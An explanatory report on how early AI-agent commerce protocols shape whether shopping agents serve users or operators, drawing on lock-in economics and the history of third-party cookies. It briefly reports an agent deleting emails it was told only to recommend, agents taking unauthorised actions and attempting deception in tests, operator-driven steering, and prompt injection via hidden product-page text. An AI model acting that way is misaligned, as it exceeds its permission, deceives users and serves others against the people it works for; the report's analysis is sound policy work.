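# How early protocol designs fix whose interests AI agents serve

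## What agent protocols are and what it means for an agent to serve its user

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user by calling services. A chatbot asked about a trip can only reply with text, such as an itinerary, while an agent can also compare fares, fill in the booking form and pay. To do this, the agent has to exchange messages with programs that other companies run, and a protocol is a shared set of rules for such messages. Agent protocols are new. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the most widely used one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024.

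When a user tells an agent to find running shoes under $150 and buy them, the request goes first to the operator, the company that runs the agent and decides its instructions, defaults and sources of revenue. The operator adds its own standing instructions to the request and passes both to the model, the trained network that reads the text and works out a next step. The model cannot check a shop's stock by itself, so it produces a search request, which the operator's software sends to one or more tool servers, programs that offer functions such as search or booking to agents. The tool servers return a list of shoes with prices and sizes. The model picks a pair or shows the user a few, and the agent sends the order to the merchant, who accepts or declines it, charges the buyer through a payment firm, ships the shoes and handles any return.

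OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the announcement of purchases inside the chatbot, has nearly the same errand as its example, with a limit of $100. Users confirmed each step, the payment token worked only for specific merchants and amounts, and the shop remained the "merchant of record", the business that makes the sale and answers for it. OpenAI gave up part of this arrangement in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, in *How does agentic commerce work*, it narrowed its checkout protocol to finding products and left merchants more room to run their own checkout. (The foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has housed MCP since December 2025.)

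Everyone in this chain gains if the user buys shoes, but not necessarily from the same pair. The user wants a pair that fits, at a low price, without spending an evening on it. The merchant wants to sell its own pair at a good margin. The payment firm earns on any pair, as long as the payment runs over its own network. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard have each built a payment credential for agents that works only on their own network. The owner of the tool server, often the merchant or a platform that hosts many merchants, gains from the traffic. The model is software and gains nothing, but its developer either sells access to it or is also the operator.

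The operator's position depends on how it earns its money. It may charge a subscription, take a cut of the sale, sell advertising, stock the goods itself or use the data. In OpenAI's 2025 design, the merchant paid a small fee on each completed purchase. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) compared this income with the many billions of dollars a year that the company was spending on its models. OpenAI's announcement stated that the fee did not influence product results, but it also listed whether a merchant had switched on in-chat checkout among the factors for ranking merchants with the same product. The convenience of buying in two taps is a decent reason to include that factor, but in-chat checkout also brought in the fee, and nobody outside the company could tell which of the two reasons explained the choice.

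### Loyalty, steering and defaults

Suppose two shops sell the same shoe, one for $124 and one for $139, and the more expensive shop pays the agent's operator 3% of each sale. The agent buys the shoe at $139. This meets the user's request for running shoes under $150, but the user pays $15 more than necessary and the operator earns $4.17. The user won't find out unless they compare prices afterwards.

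If the agent made the choice because of the payment, this is steering, which means guiding a user's choice towards what benefits the operator or a paying third party. User loyalty means acting for the user's interests within the delegated task, even when the operator or a seller would gain from something else. An agent sent to buy shoes therefore does not owe the user advice on whether swimming would be better for their knees. But following instructions literally is not enough for loyalty either, because $150 was a ceiling and almost anyone who sets a ceiling would rather pay less. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) draw the same boundary around the delegated task in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief that proposes loyalty as a legal duty for the companies behind agents. One of their examples is a travel agent program that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without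 mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.

An operator can steer an agent through its defaults, meaning what it does when the user has chosen nothing, without ever instructing it to favour anybody. Defaults can determine which shops the agent searches, which card it charges and whether it keeps the purchase history. A user shopping for shoes will set none of these, so the operator's choices stand.

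The conflict is clearest when the company operating the agent also sells products. In April 2025, Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026, it folded this into a broader agent, "Alexa for Shopping". Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether it takes advertising relationships into account. They show that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers, but not that its agent does so, and they write only that it "potentially" does.

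### Error, deception and the operator's interests

An agent can also buy the wrong shoes through simple error, such as misreading a size or making up a discount, without anyone's revenue being involved. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a security researcher at Meta told an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval, but the agent deleted them. Some failures are more serious than simple errors. The same brief cites a UK AI Security Institute report of August 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including some attempts to deceive real people. No seller or operator stood to profit from these failures.

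An outsider can also deceive the agent. In an attack called prompt injection, a thief or dishonest shop hides a sentence in a product page, and the model treats it as an instruction. Other attacks exploit flaws in the protocols instead of the model. The Agentic AI Foundation cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities in the protocols of three agent-commerce platforms, where weak checks in the payment flow let attackers in regardless of which model powered the agent.

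By contrast, when the operator's interests shape the agent, the agent is working as designed. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, describes this as the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". It treats errors separately, since faithful agents make them too. The distinction matters because operators and users both want fewer wrong sizes and fewer thefts, but an operator that earns money from steering users has no such reason to stop, and a more capable model might only steer them more smoothly. How agents come to serve one party over another concerns this kind of failure, although the line between it and deception is not always clear, since a shop that plants hidden text in its product page is trying to get for free what another shop pays the operator for.

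### Why training one model well does not settle the matter

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend. The Open Markets Institute, in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, treats the question in its title as separate from alignment and closer to the law on estate agents and lawyers. Its example is an airline ticket buyer who can't be sure that the agent looked for the best fare, because it could have charged more and taken a cut. The separation makes sense because this definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions the model should follow. For example, a model that follows instructions perfectly will also follow an operator's instruction to prefer partner shops.

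Even a completely loyal model that refuses the instruction can choose only among the options that reach it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) note in *Agentic AI* that most agents are hosted, meaning they run on the provider's computers, and can call only the servers the provider permits. If the shop with the $124 pair is not among them, the model buys at $139 in good faith. It also cannot consider return costs, or who pays whom, if the messages it receives leave them out. Outsiders cannot easily find out afterwards what happened, because only the provider can read the agent's calls to its tools.

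Gamba and colleagues drew this view from older software that also promised to act for users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. In each case, they argue, technical arrangements such as interfaces, industry standards and default settings determined whose interests the software would serve. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a similar argument about the current protocols, which in their reading contain no rules on consent, no restriction on the commercial use of data from agent interactions and no obligation of loyalty. Where a protocol sets no rule, whatever it permits becomes companies' default practice.

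Even a protocol designed to make agents serve their users may have limited effect. Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, warned in December 2025 that "Protocols don't solve for misaligned incentives and bad actors". PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* quotes him in connection with agents that buy advertising. His warning seems right but incomplete. A protocol with a field for commissions does not make an operator fill it in honestly, but without that field an auditor may have nothing to compare with the operator's accounts.

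### Whether competition would reward loyal agents

Many people would answer that the market can deal with this. Users can switch agents, an agent that overcharges gets a bad reputation, and a rival that sides with users wins its customers. The CMA calls trust "a competitive asset", and operators already make promises of this kind. OpenAI described its product results as unsponsored, and Meta says that Muse, its agent that books and buys for users, carries no advertising, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

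For many qualities the answer is probably correct. Users notice late deliveries and clumsy apps, and they leave. Steering is harder to punish because the shoes arrive, fit, and cost less than $150. To hold it against the operator, a user would have to be able to observe:

- the offers that the agent found and passed over, with their prices at that moment
- the shops that it never searched
- what the operator earned, or would have earned, from each offer
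- what a rival agent would have bought for the same request on the same day

Even then, one purchase would be weak evidence of dishonesty, since an honest agent sometimes misses a cheaper pair. Stronger evidence would have to come from a long run of purchases or from somebody who tests agents in bulk.

Users can see very little of this today, and a notice about commissions would be of limited help. As Genasci Smith and colleagues argue, disclosure works for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to, and an agent's user may never see the options the agent did not choose. A user who reads "We may earn a commission" learns that the $4.17 may exist but learns nothing about the $15. Independent testers could fill part of the gap, as consumer magazines do for washing machines. But a washing machine is the same for every buyer, whereas the CMA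 expects finer and more persistent personalisation to make steering less visible.

The user also has to be able to switch to another agent. An agent that has learned someone's sizes, habits and budget over two years is awkward to replace if that memory cannot move to a competitor, and the CMA lists this among its concerns. Gamba and colleagues note that users of recommender systems never got to choose between meaningfully different ways of recommending, because the platforms controlled the infrastructure from the start. Users of agents still have some choice, since several operators compete and people with some technical skill can run open-source agents themselves. Competition might therefore reward operators whose agents are loyal to their users, provided that someone outside the operator can see what the agent did and users can act on that information. Both conditions depend a good deal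 on what the protocols record and allow.

### The protocols now in use

No single protocol covers a whole purchase across the web, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Buying the shoes would therefore involve several. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares agent protocols with those of the early internet, gives the release dates of MCP and Google's Agent2Agent. *Future Directions* dates the two payment-related protocols from Google and Visa to September and October 2025.

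| Protocol | Released | Originator | Step of the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | November 2024 | Anthropic | Connecting the agent to tools and data, such as a catalogue search |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | April 2025 | Google | Messages between agents, for instance the user's and the shop's |
| x402 | May 2025 | Coinbase | Paying for small digital services (no use for shoes) |
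| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | September 2025 | Google | Proving what the user authorised |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | September 2025 | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout at first; since March 2026 mainly finding products |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | October 2025 | Visa, with Cloudflare | Identifying the agent to a shop's existing website |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | January 2026 | Google and Shopify, with retailers | Finding products, filling the cart, paying, following the order |
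| Personal Agent Protocol | October 2026 | Sierra and Meta, with partners | Finding a company, signing the user in, setting permissions |

The abbreviation ACP can also refer to IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, released in March 2025, which covers messages between agents and is unrelated to checkout.

No official body requires anyone to use these protocols. A protocol becomes a de facto standard when most parties adopt it, which Bucknall and colleagues attribute to network effects, since each new adopter makes the protocol more useful to the next. Whoever writes the specification then has considerable power over everyone who uses it, even without formal authority. If each party would later lose more than it gains by switching alone, the early choices stay. MCP is already in this position. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about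 15 months after its release.

The shopping protocols are nowhere near that. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, reported that 26 sites had adopted Google's protocol as of September. The newest entry in the table had only reached draft 0.1 on 9 October, according to the independent tracker poppy.md in *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026). Its backers are also hedging. Its partners Stripe and Shopify had already joined a rival protocol run by Visa, as Dina (2026) reported in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*.

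## How an early technical choice becomes hard to reverse

Stripe and Shopify can back two rival protocols at once because few shops or agents depend on either one yet. Backing both tends to get harder as a protocol spreads. Economists call the end state lock-in, where nobody gains by switching alone, even if everyone would gain by switching together. Lock-in is a form of path dependence, which means an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on current costs and preferences. Much of the debate about both ideas has been about the typewriter keyboard.

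### The keyboard

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why computer keyboards still have the letters QWERTY in the top row when nothing in the machine requires it. The layout goes back to Christopher Latham Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that its type bars would jam less often. Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R to the top row, which let a salesman type "TYPE WRITER" without leaving that row. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters that had no type bars to jam, and some of them used a layout whose ten-letter home row could spell over 70% of English words.

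Even so, QWERTY was the American standard by the mid-1890s. David attributes this more to typists than to machines. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices wanted the layout that most trained typists knew, and learners wanted the layout that most offices had. David calls this technical interrelatedness. Each new typist or machine also made the layout cheaper for the next office to use. Typists could not easily unlearn the layout, but makers could change their keys cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too, and David concluded that competition had pushed the industry to standardize too early on "the wrong system".

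Agents and tool servers depend on each other in much the same way. A server is worth building if many agents can call it, and an agent is more useful if it can reach many servers.

### A small model of adoption

One line of arithmetic captures most of the theory:

value to an adopter = own benefit + network benefit × number of other adopters

Suppose 100 companies exchange messages through an old protocol. Each company gets 10 a month from the protocol itself, plus 1 for every other company that uses it, for a total of 10 + 99 = 109. Then somebody publishes a better protocol, worth 30 in itself and the same 1 for every other user. If all 100 companies moved, each would get 30 + 99 = 129. But a company that moves alone drops from 109 to 30, because it has nobody to exchange messages with.

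| Other companies already on the new protocol | Value of staying | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 30 |
| 20 | 89 | 50 |
| 39 | 70 | 69 |
| 40 | 69 | 70 |
| 99 | 10 | 129 |

A company gains by moving only after 40 others have moved. Until then, it is sensible for each company to stay, but together they forgo 2,000 a month. The new protocol's own benefit would have to exceed 109, about eleven times the old one's, before any company would move without expecting others to follow.

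Here the old protocol came first, but lock-in can also happen when two technologies start together, as the economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Puffert's survey of the debate, *Path Dependence*, illustrates Arthur's model with numbers. Half the adopters get 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Adopters arrive in random order, and at first everyone picks their favourite. If A happens to get more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Because the order is random, even an observer who knew everyone's preferences could not have predicted which technology would win. In a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*,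 Arthur compared this to an island with no rule about which side of the road to drive on, where a dog in the road might determine which side everyone ends up using.

Neither group's favourite is better for everyone in that version. In a second version, all adopters have the same preferences, yet the worse technology still becomes standard. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B improves faster. If each had 100 earlier adoptions, B would be worth 34 to the next adopter and A only 20. Everyone still chooses A because each person compares what the two offer at the time. A protocol that leaves out permissions and record-keeping may well resemble A, because it is quick to build and its shortcomings show up later.

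People can look ahead, though, which changes the result. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) found that an industry does not get stuck with an inferior standard if its firms have identical preferences and complete information. If the 100 companies decide in turn and all know the figures, the last would follow the other 99, since it would get 129 instead of 10. The company before it can work this out and moves as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier company, back to the first. But if the first company doesn't know how much the others value the new protocol, it may wait, and so may everybody else. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) added that when a transition has to be gradual, the early movers bear most of the losses from being incompatible with everyone else.

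### The case against lock-in

The keyboard turned out to be a poor example of harm. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on a US Navy experiment from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard reportedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis searched several national libraries for the study before finding a copy with a group called Dvorak International.

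*Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) describes a Navy report on Dvorak's keyboard. Fourteen typists retrained on the keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists who had extra training on QWERTY gained 28%. The report compared single first and last tests for the Dvorak group, but averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was then the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according to one later researcher, ran the experiment himself.

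That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of four-hour training on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed. After that, ten matched typists who trained further on QWERTY improved faster than the Dvorak group. The groups were small, but the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite also put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, according to Puffert.

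Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) argue more generally in *Path Dependence* that a bad standard gives somebody a chance to make money by replacing it. They return to Arthur's figures of 34 and 20. If a firm owned technology B, it could sell below cost to the first adopters and earn the money back once B had become the better choice. Large customers could move without waiting for others. Adopters who expected 100 more to join would choose B from the start.

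Some regrettable standards are not worth replacing. If each of the 100 companies had to spend 5,000 rewriting its software to gain 20 a month, recovering the money would take more than 20 years, so staying would be reasonable. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only if people failed to reach a better outcome that was feasible and whose benefit exceeded its cost. They knew of no proven case in private markets. Their favourite counterexample is home video, where Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start but buyers still moved to VHS, which recorded for longer. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also found no case of people staying with an inferior product in the laboratory markets they created to test this. However, a laboratory market cannot reproduce years of installed software.

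### What remains of the theory

Early choices can persist for reasons other than merit. Puffert's best example is railway gauge. George Stephenson built early lines to a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have since preferred a broader gauge, and none of the original gauge-specific equipment is still in use. More than half of the world's railway routes still have Stephenson's gauge because new track and wagons have to be compatible with those already in use. Puffert also notes that, in the debate over the QWERTY keyboard, Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about typing instruction. They may have been right about Dvorak's layout without disproving David's account of how QWERTY spread.

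Foresight is also scarce when a technology is new. Nobody adopting an agent protocol in 2025 could have drawn up Arthur's table for it. As Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, there are sponsors, such as Google and Visa, that can afford to subsidise early adopters. But a sponsor will subsidise the protocol that makes it money, which may not be the best one for users.

Puffert's other reply matters more for agents. In this debate, "inefficiency" means a loss to everyone taken together, but path dependence can also decide who wins and who loses, which Liebowitz and Margolis's classification doesn't cover. In the model above, the adopters are companies, so a user's interest counts only as far as a company includes it in its own benefit. Even if the companies foresaw everything, coordinated perfectly and chose the protocol that was best for all 100 of them, their users might still pay $139 for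 the $124 shoes.

### Repairing a standard already in use

Internet security gives firmer evidence than typing tests, because the later designs fixed known weaknesses. HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, had no encryption when it became a published standard in 1996, so anyone along the route could read or alter a page. The encrypted version, HTTPS, had its own standard by 2000. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all.

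To use HTTPS, a site needed a certificate, which cost money and was hard to install even for skilled people. The site's owner would have had to pay for the change, but visitors bore much of the risk of going without it, and an owner who did nothing lost little. Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with finally making HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and simple to obtain, browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. In terms of the model, the first change made moving cheaper and easier, the second made staying less attractive, and the third moved a whole group at once.

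Other repairs are still unfinished. IPv6, the replacement for the internet's original addressing system, became a standard in 1998 but had reached only about 50% of users by October 2026. It does not work directly with the old system, which raises costs for early adopters. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, adds cryptographic proof to the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, but its adoption is still below 10%.

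Bucknall and colleagues picked these cases to show how slow repair can be, but their history of the internet also includes a fast repair. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, permanently replaced its first protocol with TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. ARPANET was a Defense Department project with few users, so the change did not depend on millions of separate decisions.

MCP already has a small example of this. In March 2025 its specification added an optional way for agents to prove that they may use a restricted tool server. It relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which the agent's software registers itself with a server on first contact. This left much of the security work to server developers, many of whom lacked the expertise. In a study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the tested servers had a flaw in this registration, and some of the flaws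 let attackers intercept authorisation codes. By November 2025, only eight months later, removing the method outright was already unattractive. The new specification switched to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim to have measured a lasting security problem in MCP as a whole, and the fallback could still be removed later if few servers need it.

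### When companies earn money from the default

In these cases, most parties had some reason to want the change, but cost and the difficulty of coordinating held it back. A flaw is harder to fix when a company earns money from it.

Suppose a checkout protocol has no field for commissions, and an operator collects $4.17 on each $139 pair of shoes. When the protocol is released, a programmer could add the field in an afternoon. Once the operator collects that commission on a million sales a year, the field would expose $4.17 million in annual revenue. The programming is no harder than before, but the operator now has a reason to call the field premature or ask that it stay optional. Its users together lose $15 million a year and would gain by paying the operator to accept the field, but each loses only $15 and probably doesn't know it. Bringing the companies together would solve the problem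 of the 100 companies, but it does not help here if the operator with the most to lose is one of them.

A company can also defend its position with a temporary price cut, which Farrell and Saloner found in 1986 can keep a competitor out permanently. In the table above, a small discount may be enough. When 40 companies have moved to the new protocol, the next one would gain 1 by joining them. If the owner of the old protocol then offers a discount of 2 a month, the remaining 60 stay. The 40 that moved are getting 69 each and would get 70 by going back, even without the discount. Once they have returned, the owner can end the discount.

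### Separating the standard from market power

Cookies, ad-funded search and app stores all left companies with revenue to defend. This does not show that a technical standard was responsible. A standard causes an incentive if it makes some way of earning money easy, companies come to rely on it, and another design would have led them to earn their money differently. If a company was strong enough to impose the same terms through any design, the standard only records market power that was already there. Three questions help to tell these apart:

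1. **Was another design available?** People must have built it or worked it out at the time, at a cost that adopters could bear. An idea that looks obvious 20 years later doesn't count.
2. **Who chose?** Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe four routes to compatibility: separate decisions by many adopters, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and converters or the use of several systems side by side. If everyone followed a leader that already controlled access to customers, market power probably came first.
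3. **What happened when someone tried to change it?** If the rule changed and the money kept flowing as before, the rule was not the main cause. If the attempt failed, the reason could be that nobody wanted to go first, or that a company with revenue at stake blocked it.

When QWERTY became the standard keyboard layout, other layouts were on sale, and many offices, typists and manufacturers chose among them. Dvorak's attempt to replace it failed, and few people switched even after computers let them change layouts without buying a new machine. The standard probably shaped how people type, though with little proven harm to them.

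The effect of a standard cannot always be separated from that of a company's market power, because the company may owe that power to an earlier standard. A firm that gained its customers through one default can use that customer base to impose the next. Whether the standard or market power looks like the cause then depends on how far back one starts.

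## Cookies: how a default setting came to support ad tracking

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website asks a browser to store and send back on later visits. Netscape added cookies to its browser in 1994 so that websites could remember their visitors. By early 1997, advertising networks were using them to follow people from one website to another. Engineers working on the official cookie standard had foreseen this, and the standard required browsers to prevent it by default, but the makers of the two main browsers left them set to allow it.

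### How a website remembers a visitor

HTTP treats every request for a page as if it were the visitor's first, so a shop built on it loses track of the customer's basket between clicks. *HTTP Cookies* (Kristol, 2001), a memoir by the Bell Labs engineer who led the work on the standard, describes early workarounds. A shop could write the basket's contents into the address of each page, but then the browser's Back button removed items, and customers could edit the text themselves. Recognising visitors by their network address didn't work either, because a whole office might share one address and home users often got a new one each time they went online.

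Lou Montulli solved the problem at Netscape after a customer asked for a solution. "Magic cookie" was programmers' slang for an identifier that programs pass back and forth without needing to understand it, and Montulli borrowed the name. Kristol and Montulli (1997), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the first official standard, illustrate the exchange with a cartoon coyote's shopping trip. The customer signs in, and the shop's server returns the next page with an extra line that the customer never sees:

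`Set-Cookie: Customer="WILE_E_COYOTE"; Path="/acme"`

The browser stores the text. When it next requests a page under "/acme", it adds a line of its own:

`Cookie: Customer="WILE_E_COYOTE"`

The server can now identify the customer. When the customer picks an item, the server sets a second cookie, `Part_Number="Rocket_Launcher_0001"`, and the browser returns both when the customer chooses a shipping method. A cookie can also hold just a number, which the server looks up in its own database.

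### How an embedded image follows a user

Web pages often include images from other companies' servers. Each of those servers can set a cookie too, which makes tracking possible:

1. A user opens an article on a news site. The page has a space for an advertisement, whose image is on an ad network's server.
2. The browser fetches the image automatically. Its request normally includes the address of the article, in a line called the Referer header.
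3. The ad network returns the image with a cookie, for example `id=7431`. This is a third-party cookie, because the user is visiting the news site and has never heard of the ad network.
4. The next day, the user looks at running shoes in a shop that shows ads from the same network. The browser fetches the ad and returns `id=7431`, along with the address of the shoe page.
5. The ad network looks up 7431 and finds the article. It now knows that the same browser was on both pages, and it can show shoe advertisements on the news site.

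The browser followed the rules throughout, since it returned the cookie only to the server that had set it. An ad network with images on thousands of sites can build a long profile of a user this way. The profile is nameless at first, but a single purchase can be enough to add a name. Kristol cites DoubleClick, an ad network that merged with the database marketer Abacus Direct. In January 2000 it emerged that the company had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge and intended to sell them.

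### The rule that browser makers ignored

In 1995, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet standards, took up the problem of how websites could remember visitors. Its working group had three designs to choose from. Brian Behlendorf wanted the browser to choose an identifying number and keep it only until the user closed the program. Kristol proposed a simplified cookie that the browser would return only to the exact server that had set it, with controls that let users inspect it. The third design was Netscape's. The group leaned towards something new and simple but soon settled on Netscape's cookies, which were about 15 months old, because too many browsers and sites already used them.

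The other designs would not have prevented tracking by themselves. Under Kristol's proposal, an ad network could still have got its own text back from every page that carried its images. Behlendorf's number would have gone to every site, so companies could have matched their records until the user closed the browser. A rule about when browsers accept cookies would have made a difference, and the group wrote one in February 1996.

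Koen Holtman, a Dutch member of the group, had worked out that third-party cookies could be used to build profiles. Kristol recalls that the group was only dimly aware of advertising networks at the time; DoubleClick had incorporated that January. The resulting standard, RFC 2109, distinguished between requests a user could check beforehand, such as clicking a visible link, and requests the browser made by itself, such as loading an image. In the second case, the browser was not to start or continue a cookie session with an unrelated site. Browser makers could offer a setting that lifted this restriction, as long as it was off by default.

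The group had nearly finished the text after seven months, but publication took another seven. By the time it appeared in February 1997, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had become a serious competitor to Netscape, and several ad networks had built their business on third-party cookies. The networks had not known that the IETF was writing a standard, although anyone could have joined the discussion. In March, DoubleClick's Dwight Merriman told the working group that turning third-party cookies off by default was basically the same as forbidding them, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". His figure was a guess, but the engineers had also assumed that most users would keep the default when they chose it.

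Supporters of the rule answered that ad networks could still show advertisements and would lose only the ability to choose them by tracking people. Yaron Goland of Microsoft objected that small sites that depended on advertising might close, making the web less diverse. Benjamin Franz had raised a more awkward objection in 1996, arguing that companies had many hidden ways to share cookie information, so a ban would give users a false sense of security and push companies towards methods that were harder to detect. The group kept the rule despite these objections.

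Netscape added a switch for refusing third-party cookies but allowed them by default, as did Microsoft. Kristol thinks this was because both companies gave their browsers away and made money by selling server software to businesses, which wanted targeted advertising. He was on the losing side, but his explanation fits what the companies did.

There was also a technical reason not to adopt the standard. It added new fields to cookies, and Internet Explorer misread them. In one of Holtman's tests, the browser returned `Max-Age=15552000`, the cookie's lifetime in seconds, instead of the cookie itself. The working group spent years fixing this fault and published a corrected standard in October 2000. By then, shops had invested in software for the old cookies. But the fault can't explain why browsers accepted third-party cookies by default, because a browser could have refused them without supporting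 any of the new fields.

| Standard | Rule on third-party cookies |
|---|---|
| RFC 2109 (1997) | Refuse in most cases; any setting that allows them must be off by default |
| RFC 2965 (2000) | Essentially the same |
| RFC 6265 (2011) | Each browser maker decides |
| Successor approved in 2025 | Each browser maker decides, but should be as restrictive as compatibility permits |

The third standard, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), calls third-party cookies "particularly worrisome" but endorses no policy on them. The IETF thus gave up its official rule, which the main browser makers had ignored for 14 years. The fourth standard, *Cookies* (IETF, 2025), partly returns to that rule. Two of its three editors work for Google and the third works for Apple. The IETF's steering group approved it on 2 December 2025 (IESG, 2025), and there is already a further IETF draft that would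 replace it.

### Repairs that depended on websites

The first big attempt to fix the problem left cookies as they were and tried to tell users what companies did with them. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) started in 1997, had websites answer standard multiple-choice questions about how they used data. A browser could then compare the answers with the user's preferences and accept or refuse cookies without asking each time.

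Microsoft gave websites a reason to use P3P in 2001, when Internet Explorer 6 began to block third-party cookies that came without a satisfactory short version of a P3P policy. But nobody checked whether the policies were true. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected the short policies of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Some sites had copied text that kept the browser from blocking their cookies. Google sent a sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted this because the browser ignored words it did not recognise. The W3C declared P3P obsolete in 2018.

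Do Not Track was much simpler. The browser added `DNT: 1` to its requests, and the website was supposed to stop tracking the user. Firefox introduced the setting in 2011 and other browsers followed, but no US law required companies to obey it, and a W3C working group spent years arguing about what "tracking" meant. Advertisers had been willing to discuss a signal that few people would switch on. In 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default, and the advertising industry's main self-regulatory group said its members did not have to honour a signal that users had not chosen. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015. The W3C group closed in 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari that same year, partly because sites could use the signal to help tell browsers apart. Firefox removed it in 2025.

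P3P failed because websites could misstate their privacy practices without penalty, and Do Not Track failed because websites could ignore it. In both cases, the browser still sent the cookie, and the company that profited from the cookie decided how to use it.

### Blocking in the browser

From its first release in 2003, Apple's Safari instead refused cookies from third parties that the user had not visited, which was close to the 1997 rule. Safari had few users at the time, so Apple did not need the advertising industry's agreement, and the industry could do without them.

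Safari still accepted a third party's cookie if the user had submitted a form to it, and Google's ad system used invisible forms to get its cookies accepted. In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled Safari users about this. Apple introduced stricter limits in 2017 and blocked all third-party cookies by default in March 2020.

Mozilla moved more slowly with Firefox. It planned to copy Safari's rule in 2013 but postponed the change, saying the rule would block some harmless cookies and miss some trackers. In 2019 it began blocking cookies from known trackers by default, and in 2022 it gave each website a separate store for third-party cookies. The ad network in the example above would then get different numbers on the news site and in the shoe shop, and could not use them to match the two visits. According to the IETF's 2025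 text, most browsers now limit third-party cookies in some way.

These changes have lasted because a browser can make them without the cooperation of websites. Companies can still look for ways around the block, as Franz had predicted. Barth notes that two cooperating servers can track a user without cookies by putting identifying information in link addresses.

### Why Chrome kept third-party cookies

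Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and earns most of its income from advertising. In January 2020 it announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. It planned to replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of browser functions that would help companies target and measure ads without giving them a record of each user's browsing. An early version, FLoC, would have sorted people with similar browsing habits into groups. Google dropped it in early 2022 after digital rights campaigners warned of discrimination and predatory targeting, as Fortune (2024) reported. FLoC's successor, Topics, had Chrome work out a user's interests and pass them to advertisers.

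Rival advertising companies also objected, because without third-party cookies they would lose much of their information about users, while Google would still know what people did on its own search engine and on YouTube. Britain's CMA took up the complaint and obtained legally binding commitments from Google in 2022. Google then moved the deadline to late 2024, to leave time for testing, and later to early 2025, subject to the CMA's approval. In July 2024 it dropped the plan. ABC News' *Google makes abrupt U-turn by dropping plan to remove ad-tracking cookies* described the advertising industry's fears about what would replace them.

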